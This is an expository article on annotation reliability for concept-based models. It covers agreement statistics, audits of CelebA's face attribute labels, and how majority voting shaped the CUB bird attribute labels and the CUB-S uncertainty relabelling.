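Whether 0.69 is good enough for "bald" depends on the scale used. Landis and Koch (1977) called anything from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, they acknowledged that their scale was arbitrary but recommended it as a useful guide. They meant it for kappa, but some medical papers apply it to AC1, which moves agreement on the diagnosis of schizoid personality disorder from "moderate" to "substantial" for the same ratings. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) considers AC1 less sensitive to prevalence than kappa but, like Vach and Gerke, rejects applying the scale to it.

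Researchers who label text usually follow a stricter rule, in which 0.80 or above counts as good and values from 0.67 to 0.80 allow tentative conclusions. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) trace the 0.80 threshold to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. He had noticed that correlations between two coded variables tended not to be statistically significant if the reliability was below 0.8. Carletta brought the rule into computational linguistics in 1996, where it became a standard for data with quite different uses. Krippendorff later called 0.80 "a pretty low standard", and a 2002 textbook suggested that only 0.90 would satisfy everyone.

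Reidsma and Carletta tested the rule by simulation. They generated 3,000 examples with known correct labels, corrupted the labels as a careless annotator might, and trained a neural network on two thirds of them. When the mistakes were random, the network did better on the correct labels than on the corrupted ones, even at low values of kappa. When the simulated annotator overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy was higher than its real accuracy. If the features were only weakly related to the correct labels, this could happen with kappa above 0.8.

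A threshold therefore cannot replace looking at the disagreements themselves. In all 100 of Anna and Ben's disagreements, Anna says "yes" and Ben says "no". This pattern shows that the problem is a difference in cut-offs rather than carelessness.

### Repeated labels and extra votes

Agreement between annotators differs from stability, which is whether one annotator gives the same photograph the same label on another day. Anna's cut-off never moves, so if she relabelled all 1,000 photographs next week she would repeat every answer, but her kappa with Ben would still be 0.74. Measuring both helps to find the cause of a disagreement. Annotators who repeat their own answers but differ from one another probably understand the attribute differently and need a better definition. If they can't repeat their own answers, the judgement may be hard, and more votes will help.

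The Spearman-Brown formula gives the benefit of extra votes. If *r* is the reliability of a single vote, the reliability of the average of *k* votes is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For yes-or-no labels from annotators who say yes equally often, *r* equals kappa. With *r* = 0.4 and five votes, the formula gives 2.0 / 2.6, or about 0.77. This is because 40% of the variation in single votes comes from lasting differences between faces and 60% from noise. Averaging five votes keeps the 40 parts and cuts the 60 parts of noise to 12, so lasting differences make up 40/52, or about 0.77, of the variation that remains. Three votes would give 0.67, and reaching 0.90 would take fourteen.

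The formula assumes that annotators make their errors independently. Jacobs and Wallach explain the same condition with height. The average of many ruler measurements approaches a person's true height as long as the ruler has no bias. But people overstate their heights on dating websites, men more often and by more than women, so averaging more of these reports would give a stable but incorrect result.

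Low reliability also limits how strongly a label can correlate with anything else. If *x* and *y* are two measures with independent errors, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of *x* × reliability of *y*)

Noise in labels lowers their correlation with other measures, an effect statisticians call attenuation. A single vote with a reliability of 0.4 can correlate at most √0.4, or 0.63, with a perfect measure of the attribute. The average of five such votes can correlate at most 0.88. So if a "high cheekbones" label correlates only 0.5 with careful measurements of the face, the annotators may still have been judging cheekbones, but with enough noise to lower the correlation.

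Attenuation can also make two labels look more distinct than they are. If annotators treat "attractive" and "young" as the same thing, and single votes on each have a reliability of 0.4, the two labels would correlate at only 0.4. A researcher might conclude that they measure different attributes, even though only noise keeps the correlation below 1.

### Agreement about the wrong thing

High reliability does not establish that single votes closely match the attribute, though low reliability rules out a close match. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 faces, 400 have high cheekbones according to a surgeon's measurements. Half of those 400 people are smiling, as are half of the other 600. Two annotators tick "high cheekbones" whenever they see a smile, except that each misses five smiling faces and ticks five unsmiling ones by mistake. The two annotators make these mistakes on different faces.

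The two annotators disagree about 20 faces, so their raw agreement is 98% and their kappa is 0.96. Both figures pass every threshold above, and adding three more annotators who labeled the same way would raise the reliability of the average vote to 0.99. However, each annotator's labels match the surgeon's measurements only about half the time, with a kappa of about zero. A concept layer that detected only smiles would match either annotator's labels 99% of the time.

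Artstein and Poesio compare such annotators to two witnesses who share a prejudice. Detecting the annotators' shared bias requires a different kind of evidence, in this case the surgeon's measurements.

### Disagreement as information

All these coefficients count disagreement as a defect. Aroyo and Welty challenged this view in 2015, and *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) places them at the start of a line of research in which disagreement can reflect ambiguity, different reasonable interpretations or differences between annotators. Language researchers now often call such disagreement human label variation, a term from Plank (2022).

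There is evidence that much disagreement between annotators does not come from carelessness. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reserves the word "error" for labels with an invalid cause, such as sloppiness or a misread instruction. It cites an analysis of two datasets that record which chatbot answers people prefer. Annotators disagreed about more than 30% of the examples, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements to error alone. People can be expected to have different preferences, but the paper also describes systematic disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another, which researchers once treated as an objective question.

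A majority vote discards any information in the annotators' disagreement, such as how borderline a hairline is. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes training models instead on soft labels, which keep the distribution of votes. A concept layer would then learn from a label of 0.6 rather than "present".

Kappa can be low even when the measurement is good, if the aim is to measure opinion. Suppose 70% of a group would call each of 500 faces attractive, and 30% would say so of each of another 500. Two people drawn at random from the group would agree only 58% of the time, and their kappa would be 0.16, which is "slight" on Landis and Koch's scale. But by the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of 25 votes per face would have a reliability of 0.83 as a measure of the group's opinion of each face. If the group were split evenly over every face, kappa would be zero and more votes would not make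 the average more reliable. One way to distinguish the two cases is to ask a second sample of people from the same group and check whether the same faces get higher shares of "attractive" votes.

That test shows whether a split is stable, but not why people split, and the smile-spotters would pass it too. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not classify variation as signal or noise in advance, which seems right for concept labels, because the same dataset can contain both. To learn the cause, researchers can ask annotators for their reasons. *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD* (2026) presents two collections of text built for this purpose, which include annotators' detailed comments with their labels.

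Looking at the disputed photographs can sometimes show why annotators disagree. The two annotators in Wu and colleagues' experiment disagreed about "eyeglasses" in only three of the 1,000 photographs, all of which showed glasses on top of the head. They had no definition that settled whether such glasses count, and using a third vote to get a majority label would have hidden that problem. CelebA provides only one label for each attribute of each photograph, so its users can't see any disagreement unless they label some of the faces again or find the same face in the dataset twice.

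## How consistent and accurate are the face attributes in CelebA?

Wu and colleagues had two annotators relabel 1,000 of the faces in CelebA. They also searched the dataset's 202,599 photographs for faces that appear twice, and then checked samples of the released labels for accuracy.

Nobody outside the labelling company knows exactly how it produced the eight million labels. *Fairness GAN* (2018) quotes a description of the annotators as 50 paid men and women from mainland China, aged 20 to 30, who worked over three months. If each label came from one person, each annotator produced an average of about 160,000 labels, or about 2,500 per working day. The description omits the annotators' instructions and how many of them judged each face.

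The cut-off for an attribute such as "big nose" depends partly on the instructions given to annotators. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, exempt only four of the forty attributes from this problem: earrings, hats, necklaces and neckties.

### Two annotators and 1,000 faces

The 1,000 photographs were a random sample, cropped to the face. The two annotators agreed on at least 95% of them for only twelve attributes: the four that Denton and colleagues exempted, three facial-hair labels, "eyeglasses", "bald", "grey hair", "male" and "mouth slightly open". Most of the 14 disagreements about hats were over whether scarves, visors and other head coverings counted as hats. The three disagreements about glasses were also about definition.

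For twenty attributes, the annotators gave the same label to 85% of the faces or fewer. They disagreed on 512 of the 1,000 faces for "high cheekbones", 490 for "pointy nose" and 466 for "oval face". Wu and colleagues call agreement on these three attributes essentially random, and Scott's pi supports that description. Pi always estimates chance agreement on a yes-or-no label at 50% or more, so the 48.8% agreement on "high cheekbones" cannot score above zero.

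However, a difference in cut-offs, like Anna and Ben's over hairlines, could produce the same result. If one annotator ticked "high cheekbones" for the 700 faces with the most prominent cheekbones and the other only for the top 188, they would disagree about exactly 512. Readers can't distinguish a difference in cut-offs from confusion without knowing how often each annotator said "yes". With only two annotators, one unusual person could also have lowered many of the figures. Either way, the words "high cheekbones" alone did not lead these two people to the same labels.

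### Faces that appear twice

The same publicity photograph often appears on several websites, so a dataset collected from the web contains copies. Wu and colleagues took pairs of photographs that CelebA assigns to the same person and kept those that a face-recognition network rated as nearly identical. They then checked the pairs by hand and discarded any in which the face differed, such as when the mouth was closed in one and open in the other, which left 5,068 pairs. The two copies may differ in brightness or other editing, but they show the same face, so their labels should match.

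Every attribute had some contradictions, from 10 pairs for "eyeglasses" to 860 for "pointy nose". Like raw agreement, these counts need correcting for chance. "Chubby" and "wearing lipstick" each have 159 contradictions, but 48% of the photographs have the lipstick label and only 7% have "chubby". Wu and colleagues therefore divide the observed contradictions by the number that chance would produce:

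inconsistency index = pairs that differ / (2*p*(1 − *p*) × 5,068)

Here *p* is the share of these photographs that have the label. The index is 0 for perfectly consistent labels and 1 for random ones. It is 0.063 for lipstick and 0.240 for "chubby". One minus the index is Scott's pi, because 2*p*(1 − *p*) is one minus Scott's estimate of chance agreement.

The denominator in Wu and colleagues' index must be the number of pairs expected to disagree by chance, although they describe it as the number expected to agree. For "bald", chance would produce about 297 disagreements and 4,771 agreements, and their published index of 0.084 is 25 contradictions divided by 297.

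"Blurry" has the highest index, 0.529, but two copies of a photograph may really differ in sharpness. "Pointy nose" is next at 0.425 (a pi of only 0.58), even though the shape of the nose is the same in both copies. Twelve attributes have an index below 0.1. Nobody knows whether the same person labelled both copies, so the index does not separate disagreements between the company's staff from individual labellers' mistakes.

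### How many labels are wrong

Measuring accuracy, unlike consistency, requires knowing the right answers. Wu and colleagues tried to establish these only for the twelve attributes that their annotators had agreed about. For each attribute, they sampled at least 500 faces labelled "present" and at least 500 labelled "absent". Two people judged every face separately, then reconsidered the faces they disagreed about and reached a consensus, which Wu and colleagues treated as the right answer.

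The table gives the results of all three studies for ten of the attributes.

| Attribute | Disagreements between two annotators (of 1,000 faces) | Contradictions (of 5,068 pairs) | Inconsistency index | "Present" labels that are wrong | "Absent" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | 0.022 | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Goatee | 16 | 79 | 0.130 | 57.4% | 1.0% |
| Mouth slightly open | 17 | 178 | 0.070 | 1.6% | 20.9% |
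| Bald | 18 | 25 | 0.084 | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| No beard | 34 | 119 | 0.077 | 1.2% | 39.2% |
| Wearing necklace | 49 | 316 | 0.233 | 55.8% | 5.4% |
| Attractive | 377 | 482 | 0.193 | – | – |
| Oval face | 466 | 535 | 0.290 | – | – |
| Pointy nose | 490 | 860 | 0.425 | – | – |
| High cheekbones | 512 | 343 | 0.136 | – | – |

The errors are very lopsided. More than half of the "goatee" labels and over two fifths of the "bald" labels are wrong, while under 1% of the "absent" labels are wrong for either attribute. For "mouth slightly open", it is the "absent" labels that are unreliable. (The abstract of the paper has those two rates the wrong way round. The table must be right, because correcting the labels raised the share of open mouths from 48% to 63%.)

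A single accuracy figure would hide the high error rate among people labelled bald. Dataset Ninja, a website that catalogues datasets, counts 4,547 "bald" labels in CelebA. At the audit's error rates, about 1,970 of these are wrong, and the company missed about 810 people who are bald. That makes fewer than 2,800 errors in the 202,599 labels for this attribute, so the attribute is 98.6% accurate overall, even though over two fifths of the people labelled bald are not bald by the auditors' standard.

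Wu and colleagues group the errors by likely cause, which they admit is speculation. Stubble makes it unclear whether someone has a goatee or a beard. "Bald", "grey hair" and "mouth slightly open" lack a clear definition. For necklaces, neckties and earrings, the company's staff may have labelled the whole photograph, whereas the auditors saw only the cropped face. If so, many of the necklace labels counted as wrong could be correct for the full photograph. They would still be a problem for a network that sees only the crop, because it would be trained to detect something outside the picture. The difference in what the two groups saw would also explain why necklaces and neckties, which Denton and colleagues reasonably thought clear-cut, have some of the worst error rates.

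### Where consistency and accuracy come apart

The company's "high cheekbones" labels are fairly stable. Their index of 0.136 corresponds to a pi of 0.86, above the usual threshold of 0.80. Yet the two new annotators, given the same attribute name, agreed no more often than chance. The company may have had an unpublished rule, or its staff may have gone by something easy to see in a photograph, such as a smile, which would look the same in both copies. The duplicates are consistent with either explanation. They show that the company applied some standard to these faces, but no one else can tell from the attribute's name what it was.

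The "No beard" labels are consistent, but they are often wrong for faces marked as bearded. A label of "absent" means that the person has a beard. The two new annotators agreed on 966 of the 1,000 faces, and the released labels rarely contradict each other on duplicates, so by both tests this is one of the more reliable attributes in the dataset. But according to the auditors, 39.2% of the faces that CelebA treats as bearded have no beard.

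The most likely explanation is that the company and the auditors each labelled consistently, but by different standards. If the company's staff counted stubble as a beard and the auditors did not, they would disagree about every man with stubble. On this reading, it's a little unfair to call 39.2% an error rate, because CelebA never defined "beard". The auditors had to supply a definition, and the percentage measures how often the two definitions lead to different labels. The company's labels may suit a user who takes "no beard" to mean clean-shaven, but not one who has longer beards in mind.

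### Checks by other people

Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), in *MAAD-Face*, had three people check 50 "present" and 50 "absent" examples of each attribute in three datasets. The checkers' judgements matched 85% of the labels in CelebA. They matched 72% in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), whose attribute labels come from automatic classifiers, and 91% in MAAD-Face, which Terhörst and colleagues made by training networks on CelebA and LFW and using them to label 3.3 million other photographs.

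The checkers agreed with all 100 of the MAAD-Face "attractive" labels they looked at, compared with 81 of 100 in CelebA, even though the MAAD-Face labels derive from CelebA. This is probably because Terhörst and colleagues kept a network's label only if the network was confident, and left about a fifth of the labels undefined. That excluded doubtful faces, so the remaining ones were probably faces that most people would judge alike. The high score is therefore weak evidence that the label works well on ordinary faces.

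For CelebA, some of these results differ greatly from Wu and colleagues' audit.

| Label | Error rate in Wu and colleagues | Error rate in Terhörst and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "Goatee" present | 57% | 6% |
| "Wearing necklace" present | 56% | 20% |
| "Bald" present | 43% | 32% |
| "No beard" absent | 39% | 18% |
| "Wearing necktie" present | 30% | 28% |
| "Mouth slightly open" absent | 21% | 8% |
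| "Grey hair" present | 17% | 2% |

Terhörst and colleagues based each figure on only 50 faces, so each could easily be off by ten percentage points. Sampling error might explain the gap on "bald", but not the one on "goatee", where they found 3 wrong labels in 50 and Wu and colleagues found 287 in 500. The two groups must have judged goatees differently, or looked at different versions of the photographs. Wu and colleagues used larger samples and documented their procedure better, but the disagreement still shows that CelebA's measured error rate depends partly on who checks the labels.

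The conflict is sharpest for "high cheekbones", where the checkers' judgements matched 88 of CelebA's 100 labels. Two people who each match the labels 88% of the time must agree with each other at least 76% of the time. Wu and colleagues' annotators agreed 48.8% of the time, so at least one of them must have departed from the company's standard far more often than Terhörst and colleagues' checkers did. People can evidently reproduce these labels under some conditions, but Terhörst and colleagues do not say whether the checkers could see the existing labels, which would have made it easier. The three checkers also seem to have divided the work, since they made just over 16,000 judgements in total, or one per photograph. Their agreement with each other therefore cannot be calculated. Terhörst and colleagues advise treating the results as indicators only.

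Liu and Guo (2018), in *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images*, took a different approach and compared the labels on different photographs of the same person. Let *R* be the share of a person's photographs that have that person's more common label for an attribute. Their measure is

200 × (1 − *R*)

which is 0 if all the labels match and 100 if they split evenly. Averaged over the 1,000 celebrities in CelebA's test set, it is 1.3 for "male", 28.7 for "pointy nose", 35.2 for "oval face" and 46.5 for "high cheekbones". The last figure means that if a celebrity has twenty photographs, four or five of them typically contradict the rest about the cheekbones. This is almost as much variation as for "smiling", at 52.8, although smiles come and go and cheekbones do not.

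The measure has two weaknesses. It doesn't correct for how rare an attribute is, so the score of 2.7 for "bald" is less impressive than it looks, because labelling 2.2% of faces "bald" at random would give about 4.5. CelebA also attributes some photographs to the wrong person, which produces contradictions even when every label is correct. Neither problem is likely to explain the result for cheekbones, since the score for "male" would be much higher if many photographs showed the wrong person. Lighting and head angle probably explain some of it.

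### Later audits and relabellings

Checking eight million labels by hand is impractical, so several researchers have searched for errors automatically. *Automated Label Noise Identification for Facial Attribute Recognition*, by Speth and Hand, was an early attempt. In *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data*, Thyagarajan, Snorrason and colleagues (2022) train a classifier on part of the data, use it to predict the labels of other photographs, and flag the existing labels to which it assigns a low probability. They searched five of the attributes and estimated that over 30,000 photographs, about 15% of CelebA, have a wrong label. Mistakes in the "no beard" label were so common among the 50 most suspicious photographs that the researchers left many of them out of their illustration to show other kinds of error.

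This method finds labels that are inconsistent with the other labels. It would miss a consistent labeling practice, such as counting stubble as a beard, because a classifier trained on the company's labels learns to do the same.

*A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) reports that a third or more of the photographs have at least one wrong label. With forty labels per photograph, an error rate of only 1% per label would produce that share if the errors were independent. Wu and colleagues' results are considerably worse. Combining their error rates with how common each attribute is among the duplicate photographs gives about 0.7 wrong labels per face, counting only the twelve attributes that people label most consistently. If these errors were also independent, about half of all faces would have at least one.

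Lu and Zhong (2024), in *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators*, used LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images, to label 1,000 CelebA faces. Two reviewers then checked the labels where the model and CelebA differed. They chose the model's label over CelebA's for 3,839 of the 40,000 labels on those faces, or 9.6%. They might have rejected more of CelebA's labels if they had also checked the ones that matched the model's.

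For some attributes, though, the reviewers' verdicts look little better than chance. They preferred the model's answer in 224 disputes about "high cheekbones" and CelebA's in 184, and split 406 to 368 over "pale skin". They upheld CelebA in 59 of 81 disputes about "no beard", the attribute that other audits single out.

Nobody has published corrected labels for all forty attributes. Wu and colleagues corrected "mouth slightly open" throughout the dataset, and *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) used their corrections to examine the original errors. These were correlated with the labels "smiling", "blurry" and "high cheekbones", so they are at least partly systematic. Other researchers have looked for logical contradictions, such as a man labelled as having both a goatee and no beard. *LogicNet* (2023) describes a version of CelebA with such contradictions removed from the validation and test labels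 but not from the training labels. Its creators had no guide to how the company had defined the attributes, so they worked out the logical relations from their own knowledge and set aside attributes they considered ambiguous.

Better definitions would not help much with "attractive", because the label records a response to a face. In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) examined which other attributes go with the label by sorting the photographs according to which group of attributes each fitted best. Among faces that best fit a group including youth, make-up and smiling, CelebA labels about 75% of the women and 28% of the men attractive. Among those that best fit a group including grey hair, facial hair and a double chin, the figures are 6% and 10%. Park and He warn that few women fall into the second group and that the women and men in it may differ in other ways, so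 the results do not prove that annotators would judge otherwise identical women's and men's faces differently. But they do suggest that the label may reflect one standard for women and another for men. A concept layer with a single unit for "attractive" would combine both standards under one name.

*Attention IoU* (2025) lists inconsistent labelling as a known flaw of CelebA, yet researchers continue to train concept layers on the doubtful attributes. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tests fairness using eleven CelebA attributes, including "high cheekbones", "oval face" and "pointy nose", the three on which Wu and colleagues' annotators agreed least. The test adds an invented hiring decision for a job whose requirements include a pointy nose.

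## How good are the bird and animal attributes?

Koh and colleagues rewrote the bird labels before training, whereas CelebA's labels usually reach a concept layer as the labelling company delivered them. Other researchers commonly use the rewritten bird labels, and PyTorch Concepts, a software library for building concept models, supplies the same selection of attributes in *torch_concepts.data.CUBDataset*. The quality of a bird label therefore depends on both a crowd worker's answer about one photograph and what Koh and colleagues did with that answer.

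### From a photograph to a label

Wah and colleagues gathered the pictures in CUB-200-2011 through Flickr's image search and had several Mechanical Turk workers check each one. A worker then answered 28 questions about the bird, and each possible answer became a separate yes-or-no attribute. The question about belly colour had 15 choices, for example, so a worker who picked only "red" also answered "no" to the other 14. The 28 questions produced 312 attributes per picture and about 3.7 million labels across the dataset.

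Wah, Branson and colleagues report in *Multiclass Recognition and Part Localization with Humans in the Loop* that only one worker answered the attribute questions for each photograph, while five marked the position of the beak, the tail and the other body parts. Researchers can therefore measure how much people disagree about where a beak is, but not about whether it is cone-shaped. The attribute questions also seem harder, since they took 7.6 seconds each on average, with a lot of variation, while clicking on a body part took 3 seconds.

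The workers were not birdwatchers. They could mark an answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", or report that the relevant part of the bird was not visible. The dataset's files record this mark for every label, along with the time the worker spent (Wah and colleagues describe the format in the accompanying notes). The files do not identify the worker, so users of the dataset cannot find out whether one careless person labelled half the photographs of a species.

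Workers give one certainty mark for their whole answer to a question, so they can't show that they are surer about some options than others. Branson, Van Horn and colleagues (2014), in *The Ignorant Led by the Blind*, show a worker choosing both black and white for a bird's wings and marking the answer "definitely", which is clear enough. But Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, describe someone who is sure that a beak isn't rounded and can't decide between "dagger-like" and "pointed". If he picks "dagger-like" and marks it "probably", he appears unsure about every shape on the list, including "rounded".

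The marks show that some questions are much harder than others. Branson and colleagues show how certain five workers were about a few photographs, probably from the dataset's smaller 2010 edition. For an ivory gull, the workers were sure about the colour of the crown and the eye but very unsure about the colour of the legs. They made many guesses about a poor photograph of a whip-poor-will. A single error rate for "the bird attributes" would average over these differences.

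### One vote per species

Koh and colleagues had two reasons for not training on these labels directly. Each label came from one person with no expertise, and many of the words they could choose from have similar meanings. For example, some workers might call a species' belly red while others call it rufous, a reddish brown.

Their remedy was a majority vote. If more than half of the crow photographs are labelled "black wings", every crow gets that label. The official division of the dataset leaves about 30 training photographs per species, so a typical vote has about 30 voters. Suppose a worker looking at a crow in strong sunlight answers "grey" and marks the answer "probably", while 25 of the other 29 workers answer "black". The crow's training labels become "black wings: present" and "grey wings: absent", with no record of the worker's answer or doubt.

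Koh and colleagues then kept only the 112 of 312 attributes that at least ten species had after the vote. Copying these attributes to all 11,788 photographs produces 1.3 million labels, but they come from only 22,400 separate decisions, one for each combination of attribute and species.

Because the vote treats each attribute separately, it can lose an impression that workers share but describe in different words. If 14 workers call a species' belly red, 10 call it rufous and 6 call it orange, none of the three words gets more than half the votes. The species is then recorded as having no belly colour, although all 30 workers saw something reddish.

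The ten-species rule removes some of these problem words, because a word that people seldom agree on will seldom win a vote and so is less likely to reach ten species. The 112 surviving attributes are therefore probably more reliable, on average, than the 200 that Koh and colleagues dropped. But the rule also removes good attributes. A beak shape shared by only nine species would be dropped even if every worker recognised it. When Collins and colleagues later asked people to describe birds using all the original choices, they gave a substantial share of their probability to attributes that the rule removes.

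### What a vote can correct

Let *p* be the chance that a single worker picks the right word for a species. If *n* workers answer independently, the right word wins when more than half of them choose it, which happens with probability

Σ *C*(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

where *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* workers out of *n*. For 30 photographs, the sum runs from 16 to 30.

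| Chance that one worker picks the right word | Right word wins with 30 photographs | Right word wins with 100 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 82% | 97% |
| 40% | 10% | 2% |

In the first row, the workers make careless errors with no consistent bias. Voting reduces the share of wrong labels from 40% to 18%, and more photographs would reduce it further.

The second row describes a belly that an ornithologist would call rufous and that 60% of workers call red. Before the vote, 40% of the photographs had the right word, but after it, nine out of ten species like this one have the right word on none of their photographs. Extra votes make this wrong result more likely. Voting removes random error, but when most workers tend to choose the same wrong word, it puts that word on every photograph of the species.

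The 82% also depends on the votes being independent, which nobody can check without knowing who cast them. If three workers had labelled ten photographs each, and each always used the same word for the species, there would be only three independent votes, and the right word would win 65% of the time.

The finished labels also do not show which votes were close. Votes of 16 to 14 and 30 to 0 both become "present". But Wah and colleagues published a table of how often, in percentages, people thought each attribute was present in each species. A developer could use that table to find the doubtful cases, or train on the percentages instead.

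### From this bird to its species

A majority vote can produce wrong labels even when every worker is right. Male indigo buntings are bright blue in the breeding season, and females are brown. Suppose the training photographs show 18 blue males and 12 brown females, and all thirty workers report the colour correctly. Blue wins the vote, so the 12 females are labelled blue too, and 40% of the colour labels are wrong for the bird in the photograph.

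Koh and colleagues acknowledge that treating all birds of a species as having the same attributes is an approximation. They note exceptions where males differ from females, where young birds differ from adults, and where a bird is partly hidden. They consider the approximation "mostly true for this dataset" but don't give a figure for how often it fails.

The dataset records which parts of each bird are visible, but Koh and colleagues did not use this information in training. A bird photographed from behind is still labelled "white belly" if its species has one, so the network has to predict that label from the rest of the picture, for example by recognising the species and reproducing its list of attributes. When they simulated a person correcting the model, they did use the visibility records, and set every hidden attribute to "absent". The same unseen white belly would therefore be labelled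 present during training and absent during correction.

The vote changed the construct being labelled from whether this bird shows a white belly to whether its species typically shows one. Here "typically" means in more than half of a particular set of Flickr photographs, as judged by workers who are not birdwatchers. The training label is a poor measure of the bird in the picture under Borsboom and colleagues' causal definition of validity, because that bird's appearance affects the label only through one vote in thirty.

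The label may be quite good as a measure of the species, and it is easier to check, because a field guide gives the colour of a bunting's belly. But someone who sees a photograph of a brown bunting beside the concept layer output "blue wings: 0.94" will take the number as a claim about that particular bird. The labels don't support that reading, even if all 22,400 votes were correct.

Wah and colleagues collected the labels for yet another purpose. They were building a system that helps people identify a bird by asking them questions, such as whether its belly is striped. To choose good questions and learn from the answers, the system needs the probability that a person looking at a given species will answer "yes". Branson and colleagues estimate it as

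(*βq* + *y*) / (*β* + *n*)

where *n* is the number of labelled photographs of the species, *y* is the number of "yes" answers, *q* is the share of "yes" answers over all species, and *β* sets how strongly the estimate leans towards that overall share when data are scarce. With 18 "yes" answers from 30 photographs, an overall share of 10% and *β* = 10, the estimate is 19/40, or 0.475.

For this purpose, a mistake that everyone makes does no harm. If most people call a rufous belly red, the system's users will too, and the system should allow for that. The workers' answers are a sensible measure of what untrained people say when they look at a species. They became doubtful only when developers began treating them as facts about birds. Branson and colleagues also had a reason to keep the percentages. They point out that reducing a species to a list of yes-or-no attributes loses some information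 about how people answer, and that separate estimates for each species usually give better results if there is enough data.

### A table of animals

The species percentages in the bird dataset have a similar format to the table in Animals with Attributes 2, which has 4,250 values, one for each attribute of each kind of animal.

The numbers in the bird and animal tables mean different things. In the bird table, a 60 for "white belly" means that workers ticked the attribute in 60% of cases. The animal values come from psychologists' rating studies and measure how strongly people associate a feature with a kind of animal. A participant might rate a feature highly because nearly every animal of that kind has it, or because it is the first thing that comes to mind, and the average rating does not distinguish between these reasons. A developer who needs yes-or-no labels must also choose a cut-off,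 and the rating scale has no natural point where "absent" becomes "present".

As with the birds, the animal labels suited an earlier use better. Lampert and colleagues wanted to recognise animals without training pictures of them, so they needed general descriptions of each kind, not of individual animals.

The two datasets also need different repairs. The bird dataset still contains a worker's answer for each photograph, so a developer can undo the vote and use the original labels, which are noisy but are about the bird in the photograph. The animal photographs were never labelled individually, so someone would have to do that. Asking more people to rate "cow" would make the average more reliable, but it would provide no evidence about the colour of any cow in the dataset.

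### Asking people again about the same birds

Collins and colleagues made CUB-S, a new set of labels for individual photographs in part of the bird dataset, to record in detail how unsure people are. They recruited 89 participants through Prolific, a website for online studies, and had each one answer all 28 questions about two photographs, which produced 4,984 answers.

Instead of giving a single certainty rating, each participant selected every choice that seemed plausible and then dragged a bar to rate each one from 0 to 100. Someone who hesitated between "dagger-like" and "pointed" could enter 70 and 30 and leave "rounded" at zero. The photographs all came from the test set, and Collins and colleagues picked about half of them because several trained models had misidentified the species. CUB-S is therefore a sample of unusually difficult pictures, and its results probably overstate how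 much trouble people have with an average one.

Collins and colleagues tested whether the participants' percentages were calibrated. If someone is well calibrated, the attributes she rates at 70% are present about 70% of the time. To calculate the expected calibration error, they grouped the answers by stated probability, took the gap between the stated probability and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size.

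Most participants did reasonably well, and a few did very badly. But Collins and colleagues warn that easy zeros flatter the scores, since hardly any bird is purple and nearly everyone leaves "purple" at zero. Suppose a participant correctly gives 0% to 280 of the 312 attributes for a bird. She gives 90% to each of the other 32, and only half of those are present. Her expected calibration error is

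(280 × 0 + 32 × 0.4) / 312 = 0.04

which looks excellent, even though she was badly overconfident about every attribute she selected.

Across all participants, small probabilities were too low and large ones too high. Collins and colleagues suggest that people save effort by selecting only a few of the possible colours and by rounding a high probability up to 100. The form also influenced the answers, as its bars started at 50 and 50 is one of the most common values in the data. Some participants regularly gave the choices for one question probabilities that added up to more than 100, which can be reasonable for a bird with two colours on its back but may also reflect overconfidence.

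Collins and colleagues scored participants' calibration against the original labels, averaged over all birds of the same species. They defend these averages as much less noisy than the new answers, but stress that they are "not definitive ground truth". Under this scoring, a participant who looks at a brown female bunting and assigns 100% to "brown" is marked wrong if the species average is blue.

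Errors in the standard can produce the pattern that Collins and colleagues found. Participants who saw every bird perfectly and answered only 0% or 100% could still look overconfident at both ends of the scale. If the species averages missed one in ten of the attributes that are really there, answers of 100% would appear to be right only 90% of the time. If the averages included a few attributes that aren't there, some answers of 0% would appear too low. The risk is greater than usual in CUB-S, because one reason a model might misidentify a bird is that the bird doesn't look typical of its species.

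The participants did make real mistakes, though, and Collins and colleagues found some by checking answers by hand. People rarely selected "buff", a pale yellowish brown, even when it was the right word. Voting cannot correct a shared habit like this, and the workers who labelled the original dataset may well have had it too. One participant also gave a confident answer about the shape of a wing that was hidden from view.

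CUB-S also gives limited evidence of how much people agree with each other. The original files cannot provide this because they have only one answer per question for each photograph. Most of the relabelled photographs also have a single annotator, but a few have several, according to the notes published with the data (*CUB-S*). In the examples that Collins and colleagues show, answers vary considerably between annotators, most of all for wing shape and wing pattern.

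The researchers report no agreement coefficient for these answers. The published data identify each participant by a random code, so another researcher could calculate one for the photographs with several annotators. The result would be a rough guide at best, because there are so few of these photographs and so many were chosen for their difficulty. To estimate agreement across the whole dataset, several people would need to label a representative sample of its photographs. Having an ornithologist check the disputed birds would also show how often the majority's label is wrong.

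## Do annotators mean the same thing by an attribute word, and do experts do better?

Annotators can disagree about an attribute because one of them made a slip, because the case is unclear even under a shared meaning, or because they mean different things by the word. For example, when a crowd worker calls a bird's belly red and an ornithologist calls it rufous, the worker may have clicked the wrong colour. The belly may also be so close to the boundary between the two colours that he could have answered either way. Or he may use "red" to include reddish-brown.

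More votes help with slips and unclear cases, but when annotators mean different things by a word, a majority vote only shows which meaning is more common among them.

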